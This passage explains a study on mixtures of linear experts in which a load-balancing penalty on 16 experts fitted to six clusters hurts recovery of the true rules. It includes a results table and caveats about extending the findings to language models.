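The eight languages were equally common, so experts could specialise perfectly and still share the load evenly. In *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026) tested a case where specialisation and even load conflict. They generated data from six clusters, each with its own linear rule, and fitted 16 experts with a penalty for uneven average use. They counted a run as successful if the fitted model closely matched the true distribution.

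The table shows results over 20 random seeds. The effective number of experts would be 16 if all were used equally. The true values are 6 for equal clusters and 3.8 for unequal ones.

| Penalty strength | Effective experts, equal clusters | Effective experts, unequal clusters | Successful runs, equal clusters | Successful runs, unequal clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 100% | 85% |
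| 0.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 100% | 85% |
| 0.4 or more | higher | higher | 25 to 45% | 25 to 45% |

Mild balancing did no harm, but strong balancing prevented most runs from recovering the true rules, even with equal clusters. One likely reason is that 16 experts cannot be divided equally among six clusters. If every expert served only one cluster, some clusters would have two experts and others three or more, so the experts' loads would differ. Equalising the loads would require some experts to serve several clusters.

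When Candocia and colleagues trained models without the penalty, they could also remove all but about six of the 16 experts afterward without losing accuracy, while strongly balanced models needed nearly all of them.

These results do not show that language models can do without balancing. The experts were simple linear functions, all of them ran on every input, and the router's experts started at randomly chosen data points, so most clusters already had one nearby. Some unsuccessful runs might also have succeeded with more than the 10,000 updates allowed.
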